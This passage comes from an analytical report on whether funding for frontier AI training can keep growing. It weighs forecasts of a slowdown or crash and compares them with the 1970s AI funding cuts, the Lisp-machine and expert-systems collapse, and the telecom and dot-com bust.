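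Some methods also work better at larger scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grows as developers use more compute. Past estimates of algorithmic progress may therefore include gains that appeared only because training runs kept getting bigger.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how to separate efficiency gains at constant compute from those that depend on larger scale. A company trains a model with 1 × 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The second model would have needed 10 × 10^25 with the 2025 methods, so the new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. The company then tries the new methods at the 2025 scale and finds that the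 old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, so the gain at constant compute is only 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks the distortion is small in practice, because companies probably measure progress every few months, before scale has changed much. It could matter more over a spending cut lasting several years.

### Whether funding growth can last beyond 2029

According to a 2025 forecast, developers cannot keep up the pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. The forecast starts from the cost of a training system, meaning all the machines a developer uses to train one model. The largest systems cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and were expected to cost $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. If that trend continued, one would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

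The next premise is that no company could pay the 2030 price if AI were merely a useful product. Compute in the largest systems had been growing about 3.55-fold a year, mostly because companies spent more. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only as computing got cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Compute would grow 2,000-fold in the six years to 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years. Developers would also run short of new text to train on at about the same time, so each extra operation would improve a model less.

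The 22-year estimate could be too long or too short. If chipmakers had to accept lower profit margins, developers might reach the same compute almost three years sooner. Spending might also keep growing by 10 percent a year, which would raise compute growth to about 1.55-fold a year. But chipmakers pay for research out of chip sales. If sales stopped growing, research might slow, and chips would then get cheaper more slowly.

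Revenue in 2026 is consistent with this forecast. A company that replaced a $770 billion system every two years would spend $385 billion a year. At Bain's ratio of capital expenditure to revenue, it would need about $1.5 trillion in annual revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate, so to reach $1.5 trillion by the end of 2030, it would have to more than double its revenue every year. It has recently grown much faster than that, but its growth has slowed, and OpenAI's revenue has stalled.

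Kaplan's figures give reason to doubt that it would matter much if the largest systems stopped growing. The forecast assumed that the 2026 systems could train models with about 4 × 10^27 operations, but most of that year's Claude models used less than a fortieth of that. If developers can improve on the best models with much smaller training runs, a limit on the size of the largest system would slow progress less, though it would still reduce the number of experiments they could run.

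Compute growth could slow even while developers have money. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The leading developers' compute has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the world's total. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that together they still use less than half, but expects their growth to depend more on total production within a few years. Under the rule of Whitfill and colleagues, going from fourfold to 2.5-fold growth in compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by a third, even without a revenue shortfall.

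The same fact could help developers in a crash. Others own or use more than half of the world's AI compute, so a developer with cash could take over machines that other customers gave up. Its own compute could then keep growing while chip sales fell.

### What a developer could afford after a crash

One argument against fearing a funding collapse is that AI research can continue on far less than investors have promised. Suppose one leading developer survives with 2 to 4 gigawatts for research and training and another 2 to 4 gigawatts for serving customers. At $10 billion per gigawatt each year, it would need annual revenue of $40 billion to $80 billion to cover the cost. At $15 billion per gigawatt, the upper end of Amodei's range, it would need $60 billion to $120 billion.

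The reply assumes that a crash before 2031 would leave the largest models with at least a third of the compute they would otherwise have had. Without a crash, they might use 200 to 400 times as much compute as the models in service in late 2025, and a third of that would still be about 70 to 130 times as much. At that rate of growth, losing two thirds of the compute would set them back little more than a year. Surviving companies could also hire researchers from failed ones and buy their half-built data centres.

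Both leading developers have already reached this range of revenue, four years before 2030. Anthropic spends nearly $40 billion a year on compute, well within its sales. OpenAI has annualized revenue of about $50 billion but spends more than twice that, so it would have to cut its plans severely to cover its spending from revenue.

These are revenues before a crash, though. If Anthropic lost half its sales, its revenue would fall to $34 billion a year, below the range, and it would still owe money on its compute contracts. The range also leaves little or nothing for salaries. A developer whose budget covers only a fixed number of gigawatts fits the second row of the table above, where research continues but yields less each year.

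### Investors who want profits sooner

Another argument for slower progress, made in spring 2025, starts from the observation that investors seemed to be betting much more on the next Google or Meta than on AI that would transform the economy. They valued OpenAI, whose advantage was its brand and huge number of users, at about $260 billion. They valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, although it seemed to lead in programming, which many people considered the quickest route to AI that can do its own research.

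In a falling market, such investors would demand profits. Developers would move people and compute from ambitious research to products such as automated customer service, and would have to fund new data centres from their own growth. On this argument, the change would come within 12 to 18 months, by about autumn 2026.

The pressure that the argument predicted has not come on the expected scale. Anthropic raised $81 billion from its share sale in November 2026, and investors were still funding OpenAI's losses. The argument also assumes that research and products are rivals, but programming tools have become a major source of revenue and help AI researchers. OpenAI's stalled revenue could still create the predicted pressure later.

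Even after a spending cut, much of the research could move to companies that don't need outside investors, such as Google. The American and Chinese governments might also fund research if private money ran out, since each would fear falling behind the other. These companies and governments could sustain research without restoring its earlier growth.

| Forecast | Path it implies | What would count against it |
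|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues: capability growth slows with compute growth | Slower growth path | Capability growth that holds up for years after compute growth slows |
| Funding for training systems reaches its limit about 2029 | Slower growth path, possibly after a bust | Developers earning trillions of dollars by 2030, or advancing without larger systems |
| A surviving developer continues on $40–80 billion a year | Temporary dip, or a mild form of the slower growth path | A crash that takes customers as well as investors |
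| Investors force developers to seek profits | Slower growth path | Investors continuing to fund large losses through a falling market |

None of these is a forecast of an AI winter. Forecasts of a crash are often about share prices, as Todd's was in 2024, and research can continue when share prices fall. The few probabilities available are hard to use. One sceptic gave about a 20 percent chance that developers would keep scaling up rapidly to 2031 and that models would keep improving as a result. The other 80 percent covers everything from steady but modest progress to collapse, so it is not the probability of a crash.

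Scaling laws describe how much a model improves with a given increase in compute, regardless of who pays for it or when. A halt in spending is therefore not proof that scaling has stopped working, though sceptics sometimes treat it as such. If developers merely ran out of money, more compute would improve their models again once they could afford it. A lasting downturn is more likely if extra compute stops producing improvements that customers will pay for, because new funding would not then restart the feedback loop.

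## What earlier technology busts show

People who argue about an AI downturn usually cite three earlier episodes: the cuts to AI research in the 1970s, the collapse of the expert-systems business in the late 1980s, and the telecommunications and dot-com bust of 2000 to 2002. Much of the funding disappeared in each case, but it had come from different sources and stopped for different reasons. Internet use kept growing through the dot-com bust, whereas the expert-systems industry never recovered.

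### Government cuts in the 1970s

AI had almost no commercial revenue in the early 1970s. In the United States, it depended heavily on ARPA, a military research agency later renamed DARPA, which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, suggests that AI depended on ARPA mainly because it had not produced anything with clear commercial potential, which might have attracted other sponsors.

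Britain's main funding body for university science cut its support for AI after a single report appeared in 1973. The body's head, Brian Flowers, had asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review the field, according to the AI pioneer McCarthy in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. Lighthill's report, *Artificial Intelligence*, offered only a lay person's view, based on two months of reading and talking to researchers. It supported work on industrial automation and on computer analysis of the brain, but opposed funding attempts to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, says the recovery took ten years.

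The funders may have made up their minds beforehand. According to Communications of the ACM, they commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, in Edinburgh.

In the same year the US Congress, worried about the military's power over universities, barred ARPA from funding research with no direct military use. This affected the leading laboratories most. Elsewhere, AI kept growing. The AI group within the ACM, a society of computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Communications of the ACM cites this growth as one reason to reject the idea of a general AI winter in that decade. Membership measures interest rather than funding, so the best-known laboratories could have been short of money while the field attracted more people.

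Hardly anyone was selling AI at the time, so this episode can't show how a revenue shortfall spreads. It does show that outside funding can disappear for reasons that have little to do with a technology's progress, such as a new law on military research. In Britain the money came back in 1983 through the Alvey programme, which government and industry funded in response to an ambitious Japanese computing project. That precedent suggests that rivalry could lead governments to fund AI research if private money ran out.

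### Expert systems and Lisp machines

Expert systems applied rules drawn from interviews with specialists. The best-known one, XCON, started with 480 rules and turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into assembly plans. DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. Other companies wanted similar savings. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985.

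Many of these programs ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used. Phillips puts the market for them at $85 million in 1985 and $200 million in 1986, when Symbolics had 58 percent of it. This industry is the closest precedent in AI for a loop between revenue and investment, although it also received government money. DARPA had begun its large Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, and the Star Wars missile-defence programme led DARPA to fund many expert systems, often on Symbolics machines.

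Symbolics' sales then fell quickly, as Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues show in *Symbolics, Inc.*

| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

Symbolics' product revenue dropped 45 percent in two years. Customers who already owned a machine spent more on training and consulting, but not enough to make up the difference. Horton (1988), in *Re: Symbolics stock*, reposted a trade article that put the company's loss for fiscal 1987 at more than $25 million.

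Cheaper computers caused much of the decline in sales of specialized AI machines. Firms such as Sun sold general-purpose workstations to a far larger market, which gave them more money to spend on improvements. Phillips reports that a Symbolics machine was much better for AI work but cost about twice as much. Its price had also fallen from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, so the company had to sell three and a half times as many machines to earn the same revenue, but by 1987 almost everyone who wanted one already had one.

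Expert systems were expensive to keep up. By 1989, DEC had assigned 59 technical staff to maintain its own, and few companies could afford that. The programs could not learn, and they became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. Even a good one might help with only a small part of someone's job. Medical diagnosis, for example, takes up little of a doctor's work, according to Senator. The cost of upkeep seems to have mattered at least as much in the collapse as poor performance, which is Roman and Bertolotti's explanation.

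Sales fell before the government programmes ended. Symbolics' product revenue dropped by 19 percent in fiscal 1987, and its rival Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) went bankrupt that April. DARPA gave up its flagship project, a self-driving military vehicle, only at the end of the year, and then moved its computing funding to high-performance machines. This order suggests weak sales began the decline and government cuts deepened it. But the two causes are hard to separate because some of the lost customers had been spending government money. Graylin and colleagues link part of Symbolics' lost revenue to the end of Star Wars funding.

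Symbolics also signed ten-year office leases in 1986 for the growth it expected. It then had trouble subletting the offices, and the leases were still a burden when it filed for bankruptcy in January 1993. Losses also spread between companies through ownership and supply links. Texas Instruments had bought a quarter of LMI in 1983. In 1987, Texas Instruments' automation and AI business lost money, partly because a major customer, which Tech Monitor presumed was LMI, had gone bankrupt.

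Computers kept improving throughout the slump, but this didn't save the companies that had led the boom. By 1999 an ordinary DEC workstation could emulate a Symbolics machine at about the speed of the original chips. If technology improves during a downturn, customers may therefore come back but buy from other companies. An AI developer could have the same problem if customers decided a much cheaper rival model was good enough.

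The length of this winter depends on how it is measured. Senator dates it from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, based on research topics and applications. Communications of the ACM describes a slump of two decades, based partly on how often books mentioned AI, which by 2010 had fallen to less than a third of its peak. On either account, the field recovered through different methods. Researchers had worked on neural networks since the 1980s under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, and their work became the deep learning behind today's models. Rule-based processing survived as a feature of databases and other business software.

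### The telecommunications and dot-com bust

The telecommunications boom involved far more customers. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) traces it to changes in technology and regulation that made the industry's future very hard to forecast. Companies invested heavily because they expected demand to soar. Capital spending by publicly traded telecommunications companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002 (Doms, *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*).

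During the boom, people often repeated that internet traffic doubled every three months, which would be sixteenfold growth in a year. *Bytes and bits* (Odlyzko, 2002) estimates that traffic on the main American networks was really doubling about once a year, from 10,000–16,000 terabytes a month in December 1999 to 40,000–70,000 two years later. A company that planned two years ahead using the popular figure would have expected traffic to grow 256-fold, when it actually grew about fourfold. The industry's revenue fell short because growth forecasts were too high, even though traffic was doubling each year.

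Supply grew even faster than demand. Odlyzko (2002) calculates in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, companies increased the length of long-distance fibre in the United States about fivefold, and better equipment let each fibre carry about a hundred times as much. Potential capacity therefore rose about 500-fold, while Odlyzko estimates that traffic grew only 16- or 17-fold. If the two had been in balance in 1997, capacity was about 30 times too large by the end of 2001, and traffic would have had to double every year for another five years to fill it. Coffman and Odlyzko say in *Growth of the Internet* that the crash came when investors realised how far capacity exceeded traffic.

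Companies that forecast demand correctly could still fail. Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, assumed that traffic would double each year, but it also assumed that rivals would struggle to get the cable, ships and permits they needed. Competitors who expected much faster growth got them, and Global Crossing went bankrupt, as did WorldCom and many smaller companies. An AI developer that forecasts its own market carefully, as Amodei says Anthropic tries to, could still suffer if others build too much and prices collapse.

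Equipment makers had also lent their customers money to buy equipment. Lucent, for example, agreed in 1998 to lend the telecommunications company Winstar up to $2 billion. When Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, Lucent lost both a customer and money it had lent. Nvidia's guarantees for its customers could expose it to similar losses.

Dot-coms, the internet start-ups that gave the bust its name, contributed less to the fall in investment than telecommunications companies did. Venture capital outside health care rose from $18 billion in 1998 to $98 billion in 2000, and figures in Doms imply that it fell back to about $16 billion by 2002. But Doms estimates that dot-coms caused only 8 to 13 percent of the fall in business spending on information technology (IT) between 2000 and 2002. Telecommunications companies caused more than two thirds of the fall in 2001 and nearly all of the smaller fall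 in 2002. These estimates rest on rough assumptions about how much such firms spent on IT.

### Different recovery times

| | AI research, 1970s | Expert systems and Lisp machines | Telecommunications and dot-coms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Governments | Companies, venture capital and government | Shareholders, lenders and equipment makers |
| What disappointed | General-purpose AI in Britain, military usefulness in the US | Upkeep costs, and machines no longer worth their price | Traffic growth |
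| Fall in money | Deep at a few laboratories | Symbolics' product revenue fell 45% in two years | Telecommunications investment fell about 60% in two years |
| Use of the technology | The research community kept growing | Lisp machines disappeared, while rules survived inside other software | Traffic kept doubling each year |
| Recovery of investment | About ten years in Britain | One to two decades for AI as a whole | About three years for IT, longer for telecommunications |
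| Recovery of share prices | No shares to recover | Symbolics and LMI went bankrupt | About 15 years for the Nasdaq |
| What ended the slump | Rivalry with Japan | Different methods | Growing use and cheaper equipment |

Use of computers and networks kept growing through the 2000 bust. American productivity grew by over 4 percent a year after the crash, faster than before it, which suggests that companies were benefiting from the technology even as investors who had paid for some of it lost their money.

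Investment took longer to recover. Total business spending on IT fell by 17 percent in 2001, stayed flat in 2002 and rose by 15.5 percent in 2003. That brought it to within 4 percent of its level at the end of 2000. If it had kept growing at the average rate of the late 1990s, it would have been more than 50 percent higher. Telecommunications companies were still investing less than half as much as at their peak.

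Growth did not fully return to its old rate either. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2005) found that IT investment, adjusted for falling prices, grew by an average of 24 percent a year from 1995 to 2000 but by 15.6 percent in 2004. The bank suggests that the market had matured. Most companies already had computers and networks, so lower prices now led them to upgrade rather than buy their first systems. The late 1990s may also be an unfair comparison, since overbuilding had inflated the growth rate.

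Shareholders took the longest to recover from the dot-com bust. The Nasdaq fell by 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not return to its peak until 2015. Many of the companies that had led its rise were gone by then, so investors who held only those companies never recovered their losses.

This one bust therefore offers some support for all three paths AI spending might take. Telecommunications investment fell by more than half and stayed low, which is close to a winter. IT investment as a whole dipped briefly and then grew more slowly than before. Someone who predicts that AI will repeat the dot-com bust could mean either of these outcomes, or only that share prices will crash.

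### How well the cases fit today's AI

Today's AI companies have far more paying customers than those of the 1980s. OpenAI and Anthropic together brought in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 135 times the value of the Lisp-machine market in all of 1986, before adjusting for inflation. AI is therefore less likely to lose most of its income because one government agency changes its priorities. But investment has also grown, and Senator cites corporate AI investment of more than $252 billion in 2024, compared with about $1 billion in 1985. The telecommunications companies also had large revenues, but they went bankrupt because they had planned for larger ones.

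The way capability improves is a stronger reason to doubt the comparison with expert systems. People had to write every rule in an expert system by hand, and each new rule added maintenance work. AI developers can now train a better model and sell it to the same customers within months. If a disappointing model caused a slump today, the next model could end it, which was never likely with expert systems.

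Senator also thinks that today's specialised hardware is in a stronger position than Lisp machines were. Small companies made Lisp machines in small numbers, mostly for research laboratories, whereas AI chips come from some of the richest companies in the world and are part of ordinary computing infrastructure. A cheaper general-purpose machine is therefore unlikely to displace Nvidia's chips as Sun's workstations displaced Symbolics' Lisp machines. Companies that sell AI models have less protection, because their customers can switch to a rival without buying new hardware.

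Unused fibre lasts for decades, while AI chips wear out or become obsolete within years, which weakens the comparison between them. At the 30 percent annual depreciation assumed in *GATE*, a chip stock that nobody replaced would lose more than four fifths of its capacity in five years. Unlike the buyers of bankrupt fibre networks, someone who bought chips cheaply after a crash could not wait five years for demand to catch up.

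Rapid depreciation also has an advantage. Suppose the industry owned three times as many chips as customers needed, and demand stopped growing. If nobody bought new ones, the surplus would disappear in about three years, and chipmakers would start getting orders again. If demand didn't grow, a surplus of fibre could last for decades. Odlyzko noticed this difference within the telecommunications bust, where excess optical and routing equipment was a milder problem than excess fibre, partly because the equipment soon became obsolete.

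The most important difference may be that AI depends more on new spending to keep improving. After 2000, companies could carry more traffic over fibre already in the ground. AI companies could likewise serve more customers with existing models after a crash, and lower prices might speed up adoption. But better models require new experiments and training runs, which a long cut in spending would reduce.

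Even for computers, the bust did not stop technical progress. Doms reports that computer prices, adjusted for quality, fell 21 percent a year in the late 1990s and still fell 14 percent a year from 2000 to 2003. Computer and software companies did almost a quarter of all private research in 2002, about the same share as in the late 1990s. These were mostly established firms with profits from other products, like the hyperscalers today.

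### What a few cases can prove

People remember these episodes because they were dramatic, which makes them a poor sample of technology booms. Communications of the ACM compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas whose practicality was disputed, moved from impressive prototypes to university-linked start-ups, and won their inventors computing's highest award. But companies could use databases without hiring scarce specialists, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses. A list of AI winters and stock-market crashes leaves out such successes, so it can't show how often a technology boom ends in a bust.

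There are also too few cases to show how often a bust leads to a lasting slump. Suppose that three independent busts had all ended in a quick recovery. If the chance of a quick recovery were only 37 percent each time, this would still happen about once in twenty tries, so even a perfect record would be compatible with quick recoveries being the exception. The real record is mixed, and the cases are not fully independent, since the same fear of Japan helped to end one AI slump and to motivate funding for the boom before the next.

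Even the boundaries of a case are open to argument. The funding cuts of the 1970s look like a winter if measured by the grants that laboratories lost, but not if measured by ACM membership. The next winter looks different in South Korea, where AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Counting money in the United States and Britain will show longer and deeper winters than counting researchers around the world.
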